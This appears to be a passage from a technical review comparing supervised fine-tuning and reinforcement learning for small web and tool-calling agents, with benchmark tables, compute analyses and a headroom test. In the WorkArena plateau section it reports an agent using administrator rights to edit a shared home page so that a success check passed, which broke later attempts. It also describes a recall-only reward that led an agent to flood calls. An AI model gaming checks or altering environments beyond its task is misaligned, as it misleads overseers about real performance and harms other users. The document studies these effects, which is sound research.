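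A third run, which started from a model trained on written critiques of its actions, did about 5% better on the held-out tasks than either of the others. It took about 60 steps to match the best held-out score of the run from the base model. The weak transfer therefore seems to depend on what the SFT stage teaches, not just on whether there is one. The experiment covered one model on one benchmark and was described as an initial investigation, but its results fit those from WorkArena, where SFT and RL also used the same training tasks.

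SFT itself can transfer well. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on synthetic web trajectories raised its success rate on WorkArena by 18.2 points, although the training data included nothing from ServiceNow's software. The largest improvement was 38.9 points, on ordering tasks. That is far more than RL added to Llama on WorkArena's held-out tasks. The models and test sets differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but better demonstrations are a serious alternative to an RL stage for improving performance on new tasks.

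### Computing cost and when to start RL

To find the best time to switch from SFT to RL, Vattikonda and colleagues started RL from checkpoints at regular intervals along a strong SFT run of Llama. They measured computation in exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations. On MiniWoB++, SFT alone needed about 11 exaFLOPs to reach its highest score. SFT followed by RL reached the same score with about 6 exaFLOPs, roughly 45% less, and then scored higher.

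RL worked best when it started early, after a short SFT stage, rather than immediately. The abstract of the conference version recommends spending about a third of the computation on teacher demonstrations and the rest on RL. Once some of the student's attempts succeed, RL can improve it with less computation than more demonstrations would need.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) provides separate evidence against starting RL too soon. It started RL from checkpoints 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of the way through an SFT run. From the 21% checkpoint, the reward stayed at zero throughout RL. From the 43% checkpoint, it began to rise if the model could see the state of the task, but stayed at zero if the model saw only its past actions. The amount of SFT needed before RL therefore depends on what the model can see of the task, and the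 one-third share is unlikely to suit every agent.

The saving in computation depends heavily on whether generating the demonstrations is counted. For every epoch of SFT, the formula behind these figures counts both generating trajectories with the 70-billion-parameter teacher and training the student. Processing a token takes the teacher roughly nine times as much computation as the student, and the formula assumes that training the student on a token takes four times as much computation as having the student process it. The teacher therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the computation counted for SFT.

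A developer who already has the demonstrations doesn't need to spend compute generating them. SFT would then reach its best score after about 3.5 exaFLOPs instead of 11. SFT followed by RL would need about 4.6 exaFLOPs to match that score, assuming that a third of the original 6 went to SFT. In this case RL no longer saves compute, and the reason to add it is the higher final score. The formula for RL also has no separate term for generating the student's attempts, so RL probably uses somewhat more compute than estimated.

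The advice to start RL early is meant to get the best score from a limited budget, but a short SFT stage may not lead to the highest score RL can eventually reach. In Patel and colleagues' mathematical model, longer SFT raises that final score, and some agent developers advise continuing SFT until it stops improving. Patel and colleagues also found that when the demonstrations contain errors, SFT alone works better than RL alone on small budgets but worse on larger ones.

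### How SFT changes the best RL settings

A fair four-arm comparison needs suitable RL settings in both arms that use RL, and the best settings depended on the starting model. Vattikonda and colleagues randomly sampled values for ten hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and trained from three versions of Llama: the instruct model, one with 2.5 exaFLOPs of SFT and one with 7.6. The full analysis covers 1,370 runs, while the figure in the conference abstract is 240 configurations.

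They then used the bootstrap, a statistical method that repeatedly resamples existing results. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew a new set of runs from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recorded the best score among the runs that used each value of a setting. This estimates how well a value, such as a particular learning rate, works when the other settings suit it, and how often it beats the alternatives.

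| RL setting | Starting from the instruct model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, which selects tasks by difficulty | Helps | Hurts |
| Showing the agent its error logs | Helps | Little benefit |
| Subtracting the group's average reward | Worse than using raw rewards | Helps |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Seems to help | Helps less as SFT gets longer |
| Correcting for and limiting changes in the model's probabilities | Hurts | Can help after longer SFT |
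| Discount rate | Above 0.9 | About 0.5 after long SFT |

The discount rate controls how much credit earlier actions receive for a final reward. An action five steps before the end gets 59% of the last action's credit at a rate of 0.9, but only 3% at 0.5. The lower rate concentrates learning on the last few steps and on short tasks. Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that it makes a heavily fine-tuned agent focus more on tasks it can already handle.

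They explain the curriculum's effect similarly. A fine-tuned agent already does well on the easy tasks, so the curriculum pushes it too far towards the hard ones. SFT also made the model's choices much less varied. Variety dropped sharply at the start of training, then declined slowly. They suspect this loss of variety explains many of the shifts in the table.

A batch of 512 and a sampling temperature of 0.25, which makes the agent choose its likelier actions more often, gave the best results at every starting point. Discarding groups with no difference in reward helped in most cases. The search covered only a small fraction of the more than 50,000 possible combinations of settings, and the bootstrap can't identify a good combination that nobody ran.

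These findings are a problem for any experiment that uses a single RL recipe before and after SFT, because the recipe may suit one arm better and produce an interaction that has little to do with SFT. The computing curves have this weakness, since every run behind them used the same settings, chosen from the combined results for all three starting points. The runs turned the curriculum off and subtracted the group average, which suits a fine-tuned model. They also showed error logs and left out the correction for changed probabilities, which suits the instruct model, so neither starting point had its ideal recipe.

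### The plateau on WorkArena

Training on WorkArena stopped helping after nine or ten epochs, at a success rate of about 40%. SFT alone and SFT followed by RL both failed every attempt at 14 of the 33 tasks. Many of the difficult tasks involve sorting and filtering lists, which stronger models also found hard. Sorting and filtering make up 12 of the 31 tasks in the training and test sets, so a weakness there lowers the average considerably.

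SFT and RL probably failed on these tasks for related reasons. SFT has no examples of a task the teacher never solves, and RL has no successes to reinforce if the student also fails every attempt. More RL of the same kind would not help unless the agent first learned the missing skill some other way.

The agents' mistakes suggest what those skills are. An agent reads a page as a structured text description, which can list a button that is off the screen. The agent has to scroll to the button before clicking it, and often doesn't. Some agents tried to type "True" into a checkbox, and others repeated the same action until they got stuck.

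Rewards can also be misleading when an agent does earn them. The agents had full administrator rights in WorkArena and found shortcuts. In a task that required ordering hardware through a catalogue, one agent edited its home page to add a direct link to the order form, and the success check accepted the result. The edit remained after the attempt ended, and later agents sometimes failed because the page had changed.

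Shortcuts like this could distort the comparison in either direction. They raise the score of the agent that finds them and may lower the scores of others. RL has more opportunity to reinforce them because it rewards whatever passes the check, but the size of their effect on the reported scores is unknown.

### How much weight the results can bear

Each score comes from only a few training runs. The published description gives an average over four selected runs, but the note on the standard errors mentions the two best seeds. The standard errors measure the uncertainty in testing a given agent and leave out most of the variation between training runs. For the compute comparison, Vattikonda and colleagues averaged the best two of ten RL runs and started from an SFT run in the top tenth. The results therefore describe well-tuned training and are biased somewhat upward by reporting the best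 runs, so a developer who trains once should expect lower scores.

The best-supported result is that GRPO after SFT made Llama more reliable on new versions of tasks it had trained on. The gains of 12.0 and 7.0 points came on two quite different benchmarks and were measured against strong SFT runs, so undertraining is unlikely to explain them. It is also fairly clear that RL alone was a poor substitute for demonstrations, since the SFT-only agent beat the RL-only agent in every row, though by only a few points for Qwen on MiniWoB++. The 2.4-point gain on WorkArena's held-out tasks is too small and comes from too few tasks to show that RL after SFT helps with unfamiliar ones.

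## Controlled comparisons on tool calling

Tool calling takes far fewer resources to study than the web-agent experiment, which needed working web pages for every attempt. The model reads a request and a list of available functions, and has to write a call with the right function name and arguments. Asked for Monday's weather in Lisbon, for example, it should call the weather function with that city and day. In many of these experiments, a program compares the call with a reference answer without running any function. That answer can serve as a demonstration for SFT or as the basis of a reward for RL. Researchers have therefore compared the two methods on many small models and reached opposite conclusions.

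### The case for skipping SFT

Two papers from 2025 suggested that developers could skip SFT. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained instruct versions of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on 4,000 examples. Their reward gives one point for a correctly formatted reply and between −3 and 3 for the call, with partial credit for the function name, argument names and argument values. If the model requests Lisbon's weather for Tuesday instead of Monday, it gets three of the four matches (the function name, the argument names and the city), so the call scores 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5 and the total reward, with the format point, is 2.5 out of 4.

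The table gives overall accuracy in percent on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling. SFT used the 4,000 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. RL with GRPO then used the same examples.

| Model | Untrained | SFT only | RL only | SFT then RL | RL gain on instruct model | RL gain after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
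| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.41 | 40.67 | 46.20 | 42.63 | +26.79 | +1.96 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.04 | 41.97 | 52.98 | 47.82 | +19.94 | +5.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.97 | 36.53 | 58.38 | 35.18 | +16.41 | −1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.09 | 44.16 | 44.10 | 45.50 | +22.01 | +1.34 |

RL alone beat SFT followed by RL for all three Qwen models, and RL added far less after SFT than when applied directly to the instruct models. Much of its large gain on the instruct models probably came from learning the expected output format. Qian and colleagues found that 400 demonstrations were enough to teach the format, and SFT on 400 examples raised the 1.5B model's score from 19.41 to 40.21. Even a short SFT stage therefore left the models with much less to learn from RL.

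The 7B model had a different problem. SFT lowered its score on API-Bank, another tool-calling test, from 62.48 to 47.07, and RL then raised it to 52.60. The finished agent was therefore almost ten points worse than the model it started from, even though RL added 5.5 points after SFT and only 2.2 to the instruct model, which counts as stacking by the numbers alone. When RL improves a model after SFT, it can be partly repairing damage that SFT caused.

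Qian and colleagues think the fine-tuned models had memorised patterns in the demonstrations. These models earned more reward during RL but did worse on the tests, much like the customer-service agents in *Beyond Corrected Actions*. The ranking also depended on the RL algorithm. With PPO instead of GRPO, a short SFT stage followed by RL beat RL alone on API-Bank for all four models.

*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward of 1 if the format is right and the call matches the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise. It compared training methods on 5,518 examples and tested the resulting models on BFCL's single-turn questions.

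| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on half the examples | 81.50 |
| SFT on all the examples | 82.71 |
| RL on half the examples | 83.01 |
| SFT on half, then RL on half | 83.17 |
| RL on all the examples | 83.24 |

Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that SFT followed by RL doesn't necessarily beat pure RL, but the two differ by only 0.07 points, and the comparison doesn't isolate the RL stage. After SFT on half the examples, RL raised the score by 1.67 points, while SFT on the other half raised it by 1.21. RL therefore added about half a point more than further SFT on the same amount of data.

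### Splitting the data between two stages

The results of a larger study from the communications company Dialpad strongly favoured SFT. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan (2026) trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public datasets. More than half the examples in xLAM require several calls at once. ToolACE contains synthetic conversations, and 56% of its examples require no call. Glaive is also conversational, with no call in 73% of examples and never more than one at a time.

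For SFT they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. SFT with LoRA was best in 15 of the 18 in-distribution settings, where the test questions come from the same dataset as the training examples. GRPO was best in two and SFT followed by GRPO in one. Among the four models of up to 8 billion parameters, SFT was best in 11 of 12. These are the percentages of xLAM test questions on which those four models reproduced every reference call:

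| Model | Untrained | SFT on all the data | RL on all the data | SFT on half, then RL on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.0 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.1 | 87.2 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3 | 87.7 | 84.4 | 86.2 |

The RL reward used the same program to compare calls as the test did, with partial credit added, so SFT's lead is not a result of RL training towards the wrong target. GRPO also used substantially more compute per example.

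In the last column, the 8B model scores 87.7 after SFT alone and 86.2 after SFT and RL, but the model that scored 87.7 is not the one that went into RL. To keep the total amount of data equal, Laskar and colleagues trained the two-stage model with SFT on half of each dataset and RL on the other half. Its SFT stage also ran for one epoch, while the SFT-only model trained for up to two, so it could enter RL after training on only a quarter as many examples, counting repeats. The lower score is therefore not evidence that RL harms a fine-tuned agent.

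No arm shows how the model performed after that smaller SFT stage. RL added 2.2 points if the 8B model scored 84.0 at that point, but took away 0.8 if it scored 87.0. Both are compatible with the published results, so the gain from RL after SFT can't be calculated. Zhang and colleagues' much smaller experiment includes the missing arm.

Based on the Dialpad experiment, a developer who has a fixed set of examples and cares about performance on similar requests should use all of them for SFT instead of saving half for RL. This doesn't apply to a developer who has already used all the examples for SFT and could reuse them for RL.

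### All four arms on chemistry questions

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested all four arms on three small models. The combined arm continued from the SFT-only checkpoint, so the effect of adding RL is the combined arm's score minus the SFT-only arm's score.

The tasks are also closer to real agent work. Each of the 200 test questions requires two to six tool calls, and a later call often needs a value from an earlier one. For example, the agent looks up a compound's ID number in a database, then uses it to find the compound's molecular weight. The tools actually run, and the agent has up to 16 turns. SFT used three passes over 1,394 worked examples, and RL ran for 100 steps on 1,566 questions.

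The reward is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's calls that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference calls that the agent made). A call counts as a match only if its arguments match too. If the reference has three calls and the agent makes those three plus an unnecessary one, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.86. Training uses this score rescaled to between −1 and 1.

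In the table, Tool F1 uses the same formula for tool names alone. The pass rate is the percentage of final answers that another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged correct against a reference. The gains are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Model and measure | Untrained | RL only | SFT only | SFT then RL | RL gain on instruct model | RL gain after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Tool F1 | 85.6 | 92.1 | 93.5 | 95.8 | +6.5 | +2.2 |
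| Qwen-2.5-7B, pass rate | 54.0 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 68.5 | +6.0 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Tool F1 | 80.2 | 84.5 | 93.4 | 95.7 | +4.2 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, pass rate | 53.0 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 68.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tool F1 | 51.3 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 95.9 | +43.2 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pass rate | 24.5 | 62.5 | 69.5 | 64.0 | +38.0 | −5.5 |

RL after SFT improved tool choice in all three models. The gains were smaller than those from RL on the instruct models, but SFT had left few errors to fix. On Qwen3-4B, RL removed 21% of the instruct model's shortfall in Tool F1 and 34% of the fine-tuned model's. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it removed 45% and 34%, respectively. The two Qwen models therefore look partly saturated when gains are measured in points, but much less so when they are measured as a share of the remaining shortfall. Saturation is clearer in Llama, where RL removed 89% of the instruct model's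 shortfall and 22% of the fine-tuned model's.

SFT and RL also corrected different mistakes. Before training, Qwen3-4B left out many calls, so its recall was 73.8%. SFT raised this to 93.5%, but RL alone reached only 77.3%, probably because the model rarely tried the missing calls. After SFT, RL mainly improved precision, from 93.3% to 96.3%.

Dariani and colleagues also describe an agent that misnamed an argument, read the error message and repeated the call correctly. The demonstrations contain only successful calls, so the agent can't have learned this by imitating them. That fits the theory that RL helps an agent deal with its own mistakes. However, they give one example and don't report how often this happened, and the instruct model may already have been able to recover from some errors.

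### What the reward measures

Llama's result shows that RL can improve an agent's tool use while making its answers worse. After RL, its Tool F1 rose from 94.8 to 95.9, but its pass rate fell from 69.5% to 64.0%, a loss of 11 questions out of 200. Part of the drop could be chance, but the training set-up could also explain it.

The SFT demonstrations end with a full sentence stating every value the question asked for, so SFT teaches the model to report its results. The RL reward depends only on the tool calls. An attempt that makes perfect calls and then misreports the result still gets full reward, and GRPO makes the whole attempt more likely, including the bad answer. RL can therefore gradually undo what SFT taught about answering without lowering the reward. This doesn't explain why only Llama got worse. In the two Qwen models, better calls presumably supplied more correct values to report,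 and this outweighed any damage.

Rewarding the answer as well is an obvious remedy, but it is difficult to implement. Dariani and colleagues tried a reward that also checked whether the answer contained each value the tools should have returned. The check required an exact match, so an agent could lose credit for sensible rounding. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value. Training was also less stable with this reward than with the others. They tested it without an SFT stage, so it is unknown whether a more tolerant check would have preserved Llama's answers.

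Other reward errors can do more damage. When rewarded only for recall, the agent made 18.3 calls per question, while the reference solutions averaged 3.15. In 97% of attempts, it used up its allowed calls without answering.

Assigning credit separately to tool calls and final replies may help. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately and used each score to train only the corresponding part of the output. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint of a 7B model, this method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.36 points on single-turn BFCL questions and by 9.15 on τ², whose customer-service tasks take many turns. A poor result from ordinary GRPO after SFT may therefore reflect how it assigns credit rather than a general limit on what RL can add. The SFT-only model also trained on demonstrations from the data reserved for RL, so a gain over it can't come from extra examples.

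The two 2025 papers report different results on partial credit. When Qian and colleagues replaced it with an all-or-nothing score, accuracy fell from 46.20% to 36.72% for the 1.5B model, but only from 52.98% to 51.40% for the 3B model. Zhang and colleagues found that all-or-nothing rewards worked better on a 7B model, with 84.82% against 83.74% for the best alternative. A likely explanation is that the 1.5B model rarely wrote a fully correct call, so without partial credit, the rewards within most of its groups would have been identical. Partial credit lets GRPO learn from those groups. A stronger model already produces a mixture of right and wrong calls, and may learn to collect partial credit without getting the call fully right.

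### LoRA and full fine-tuning

How strong RL looks also depends on how well the SFT arm was trained. In LoRA, the model keeps a weight matrix *W* fixed and learns two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*. Laskar and colleagues used a rank of 32 and a scaling factor of 2, so the trained layer applies

*W* + 2*BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, *B* is 4,096 × 32 and *A* is 32 × 4,096. LoRA then trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits how much training can change the model, and may help it keep abilities the demonstrations don't cover.

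For the 4B model, Laskar and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. Their results, in percent, show how much the choice matters:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.6 | 28.1 | 45.3 |
| Full SFT | 80.4 | 22.8 | 44.1 |
| RL only | 83.3 | 25.5 | 46.1 |
| SFT with LoRA | 88.0 | 30.4 | 47.6 |

On all three datasets, RL does worse than SFT with LoRA but better than full SFT. If the study had used only full fine-tuning at this size, it would have supported the claim that RL is better. The LoRA run used a learning rate of 10<sup>−4</sup> and the full run 10<sup>−5</sup>, so a better-tuned full run might have closed some of the gap with LoRA. The comparison covers one model size and has no RL stage after full SFT, so it shows that LoRA is a stronger baseline here, but not whether RL adds less after LoRA than after full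 SFT.

The quality of the demonstrations also matters. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), SFT on uncleaned data lowered a model's accuracy by 57 points on BFCL's synthetic questions, while SFT on cleaned data left it within 3.3 points of its starting accuracy. RL after SFT on the uncleaned data could look very effective just by restoring lost abilities. Weak SFT may also explain part of Qian and colleagues' result, since their 7B model performed worse after SFT than before it.

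SFT with LoRA doesn't always beat reinforcement learning. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports a test on 100 BFCL questions drawn from the same files as the training data. GRPO raised accuracy by 36 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21 to 50), while SFT with LoRA raised it by 11 (−3 to 24). The test was a check that training had worked, not a full comparison of methods, but it goes against the Dialpad result on familiar data.

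### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In the Dialpad study by Laskar and colleagues, RL did better when models were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Of the 54 transfer settings, GRPO won 29, SFT won 19 and the combination won six. GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one point.

However, 18 of those settings involve models trained on a mixture of all three datasets, so the test data were not really unfamiliar. Excluding these settings and all models above 8 billion parameters leaves 24 settings across four models. GRPO scored highest in 17, SFT in five and the combination in one, while GRPO and SFT tied in the other. GRPO's average lead was 2.4 points. Its advantage on new data is therefore more consistent than the headline average suggests.

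The average also hides large differences in both directions. After training on Glaive, the 1.7B model's score on xLAM fell from 68.1 to 43.5 with SFT but rose to 72.8 with GRPO. Glaive never requires several calls at once and usually requires none, so SFT may have taught the model to make too few. But training the 4B model on ToolACE with GRPO lowered its xLAM score from 76.6 to 41.4, while SFT lowered it only to 75.5. More than half of ToolACE's examples give full reward for making no call, and every xLAM question needs one, so the model may have learned to skip calls too often. The 8B model did not have this problem, but the 32B model did, so a larger size alone doesn't prevent it.

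RL after SFT did not reliably keep RL's advantage on new data. The 1.7B model trained on Glaive scored 37.9 on xLAM after both stages, lower than after either SFT or GRPO alone. Across the 24 settings, the combination beat SFT alone in about half and almost always scored below GRPO alone. Because the data was divided, these results don't show that the RL stage itself hurt transfer, only that SFT on narrow demonstrations followed by RL can transfer worse than RL alone.

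Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*. They studied calls in which the model picks the right function but writes an argument in the wrong language, such as English for a Spanish request. SFT fixed much of the problem and matched or beat the RL methods in some tests. RL's gains were small and clearest on unfamiliar functions, and RL also preserved general reasoning better. Developers whose agents must use many unfamiliar tools therefore have more reason to try RL than those who can collect demonstrations of every tool.

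### Single calls and longer tasks

*Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT and RL on Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which has 120 billion parameters, far outside the small range, and had already gone through RL before the comparison. RL raised the model's score on BFCL's multi-turn questions from 54.12% to 59.50%, while SFT lowered it slightly to 53.25%. On a mostly single-turn test of business tasks, SFT raised the score from 0.84 to 0.88, and RL raised it to 0.86.

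The result suggests that a model that has already had RL can still gain from more, but it is weak evidence about whether RL helps a small agent after SFT. Chen and colleagues did not run RL after their SFT, and they warn that their preference for RL might not hold for a model without earlier RL. Their SFT also used a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> to avoid damaging the model, which may have been too low to change it enough.

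Still, the difference between single-turn and multi-turn tests fits the theory. In single-call training, computing the reward requires the reference call, which SFT also copies, so the reward adds almost no information about the task beyond accepting harmless variations such as a different order of arguments. Swamy and colleagues found that the advantage of RL-style training disappeared in a similar situation, when judging a summary required the reference text.

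On longer tasks, RL can also train the agent on the results of its own mistakes, even if the reward still comes from a reference solution. The chemistry questions used this kind of reward, and RL added one to two points of Tool F1 after SFT. For the web agents, whose reward came from the state of the website, GRPO added 7 to 12 points on new versions of familiar tasks.

Turning a long conversation into separate single-call examples loses much of this advantage. Qian and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both did this, so the model always continued from the reference history and never from its own mistakes. On BFCL's multi-turn questions, Qian and colleagues' 7B model scored 18.12% with RL alone, 0.75% after SFT alone, and 0.87% after SFT followed by RL. The RL stage restored almost none of the multi-turn ability that SFT had removed.

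The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. For single calls similar to the training examples, RL adds little after well-run SFT, and Zhang and colleagues' gain of half a point over further SFT is a reasonable estimate of how much. RL can add more when the agent must act on real tool results, but the reward must then cover everything the developer wants from the agent, including the final answer.

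## A null result and the headroom test

Vattikonda and colleagues found that GRPO added 12 points to a fine-tuned Llama agent's score on MiniWoB++. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, trained a different small web agent on tasks of the same kind and found no gain distinguishable from chance. The same recipe added up to 22 points on another set of tasks. They attribute the difference to headroom, which a developer can measure before running any RL.

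### Eighteen runs without a gain

The agent is Qwen3-VL, a model that reads text and images, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The main experiment used the 4B version and gave it each page as text. The reward was 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. Gan and colleagues ran GRPO 18 times, varying the learning rate (the size of each update), the random seed, the starting model, the limit on changes in probability, and the weight of a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the model's starting behaviour.

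They tested every agent on 11 tasks with five versions of each page, for a total of 55 episodes. The agents used greedy decoding, which means they always took their most likely output. Each page version is exactly reproducible, so every episode gives a matched pair of results, one from the fine-tuned agent and one from the agent after RL.

| Agent | Success rate (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
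|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 49.1 | |
| RL at 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, best run | 52.7 | +3.6 (0.0 to +10.9) |
| RL at 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 49.1 | 0.0 |
| RL at 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, three runs | 33.3 | −15.0 (−20.9 to −9.5) |
| RL at 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, two runs | 0.0 | −49.1 (−62.7 to −36.4) |

The best run gained 3.6 points, or two episodes out of 55. The exact McNemar test uses only the episodes on which the two agents differ, and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each agent were equally likely to win each one. The *p*-value is 0.50, which means that RL fixed two failed episodes and broke none, since 2 × (1/2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.50.

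The intervals come from a task-clustered bootstrap, which resamples the 11 tasks instead of single episodes so that five versions of one page don't count as five independent pieces of evidence. The method is also strict. If RL improved three tasks and harmed none, a resample would miss all three with probability (8/11)<sup>11</sup>, or 3%, which is enough to pull the lower end of a 95% interval down to zero. A gain must therefore cover at least four of the 11 tasks to count as credible under this method.

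When Gan and colleagues tested the agents on 25 versions of each page instead of five, the fine-tuned agent scored 44.7% and one RL agent scored 5.1 points more. The McNemar test gave *p* = 0.001, but the clustered interval still reached zero, so the gain could have been a real improvement on only two or three tasks. They then retrained that configuration with six random seeds and tested the results on the original 55 episodes. The average was 49.7%, with an interval of 47.7% to 51.7%, so the recipe adds at most three points and the earlier run was lucky.

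The third check is an equivalence test, in which two agents count as performing alike only if the 90% interval for their difference lies within a chosen margin, here five points either way. Four of the five strongest configurations passed, one of them because its results matched the fine-tuned agent's in every episode. Gan and colleagues count nine of the 18 runs as having no practical effect, six as degrading the agent and three as destroying it.

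Several obvious fixes also failed. Gradually raising the learning rate and then lowering it prevented the collapse at moderate rates but produced no gain. Using groups of 16 or 32 attempts didn't help either. Tests of every saved checkpoint found no good agent that later training had made worse.

### What the higher learning rates damaged

The damaged agents mostly stopped producing valid actions. At the middle learning rate, 63% of episodes ended in invalid output, and at the highest rate 98% did. Gan and colleagues used grafting to locate the damage. They reset one group of parameters to its values before RL, kept the rest, and retested the agent on the tasks of intermediate difficulty. One middle-rate agent scored 11% on these tasks before grafting. Its score rose to 37% when they restored the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and to 40% when they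 restored the MLP layers, which process each position separately. Restoring random groups of parameters of the same size gave 19% on average. Restoring the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, gave only 14%, although the embeddings had changed more than any other part. At the highest rate, restoring any single group failed to recover the agent's performance. Each figure comes from 35 episodes and a few checkpoints, and a related measure of damage inside the network tracked performance in the 4B model but not in the 8B model. The grafting results help explain how RL harmed this agent, but they explain little about why the gentler runs failed to improve it.

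### What the supervised stage had added

Gan and colleagues describe the 11 tasks as ones the agent has "largely mastered", and conclude that a competent small agent should get further skill from supervision. But the agent fails half its episodes. A bigger problem is that it appears to have completed one fewer episode after SFT than before. The row labelled "base initialization" has no learning rate, so its score of 50.9% appears to be the model's score before either SFT or RL.

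The untrained model scored 50.9%, compared with 49.1% after SFT, 52.7% after RL only and 52.7% after both, counting the best RL run from each starting point. RL added one episode to the untrained model and two to the fine-tuned one. Because neither kind of training helped on this grid, the experiment can't show that SFT had used up a gain RL would otherwise have made. In Vattikonda and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, SFT nearly doubled Llama's score on held-out goals before GRPO raised it again.

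A small pilot by Gan and colleagues addresses the question more directly. On five tasks, with 30 episodes in all, supervised training on expert demonstrations raised the base model's score from 50% to 80%. GRPO brought no gain from any starting point. The supervised stage clearly worked, but five tasks are very few, and GRPO also failed to improve the model that had not seen the demonstrations.

The evidence for a null result is weaker for the larger model. When the 8B agent saw screenshots with numbered labels on the page elements, one low-rate run raised its score from 63.6% to 72.7%. The agent succeeded in five episodes it had previously failed and failed none it had previously completed (*p* = 0.062). Gan and colleagues dismiss this gain as the same kind of luck they had found at 4B. That is plausible, but they did not retrain the 8B agent with six seeds to check.

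Greedy scoring may also hide a gain. GRPO trains on sampled attempts, in which the model sometimes picks a less likely output, and on this grid the fine-tuned agent succeeded in only 32% to 38% of them. If RL had raised that rate to 49%, an agent that samples its actions in use would have become much better, but the greedy score would not have changed.

### The headroom test

To check that their training code could produce a gain at all, Gan and colleagues kept everything the same and changed the tasks. They measured the fine-tuned 4B agent on all 119 MiniWoB tasks, both with sampling and with greedy decoding, and defined the headroom of a task as

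Δ<sub>head</sub> = *SR*<sub>sample</sub> − *SR*<sub>greedy</sub>

where *SR* is the success rate. In a task that asks the agent to draw a line, greedy decoding never succeeded and sampling succeeded 58% of the time, so the headroom is 0.58 − 0 = +0.58. The agent can already draw the line, but its most likely action is a wrong one. GRPO can reward the successful attempts until they become the likeliest. On the original 11 tasks, greedy decoding scored 0.49 and sampling about 0.35, so the headroom is −0.14. The advice that follows is to spend the money on RL in the first case and on better demonstrations in the second.

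Ten tasks with positive headroom made up the new test. The fine-tuned agent solved 20% of the 50 episodes.

| Learning rate | Seed 1 (%) | Seed 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 32 | 38 |
| 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 34 | 42 |
| 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 14 | 38 |

The best run gained 22 points, with an interval of +8 to +40 and a McNemar *p*-value of 0.007. Runs at the lowest learning rate, which had almost no effect on the first grid, gained 12 and 18 points. These gains are good evidence that the pipeline was not broken.

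The size of the gain is less certain. The best of six runs overstates the typical gain. The average of all six is 33%, a gain of 13 points. At the highest rate, changing only the seed moved the score by 24 points.

The way the tasks were selected probably inflates the gain further through regression to the mean. Gan and colleagues chose tasks on which greedy decoding did badly compared with sampling. The greedy rates they list are multiples of 0.2, which suggests five page versions per task. An agent that would solve 40% of all possible versions solves at most one of five about a third of the time, so a search through 119 tasks will pick up some on which the agent was just unlucky. Including those tasks makes the 20% baseline too low. Small shifts in the agent's choices during training can then raise its score even if it has learned nothing. Five of the six runs agree, but that doesn't remove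 the problem, because all of them are measured against the same baseline. Scoring the fine-tuned agent again on fresh page versions would remove it, but Gan and colleagues report no such score for these tasks. On the first grid, where tasks weren't selected for low greedy scores, going from five versions to 25 still moved the baseline by more than four points.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain everything. An agent with a true success rate of 58% at drawing lines would fail five times in a row only about 1% of the time, so greedy decoding probably is worse on that task. Gan and colleagues give both rates for four of the ten tasks, and these average 10% with greedy decoding and 47% with sampling. On those four tasks, letting the fine-tuned agent sample its actions would have brought a large gain with no further training. A developer with positive headroom should try sampling first,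 then compare RL with the better of the two decoding methods.

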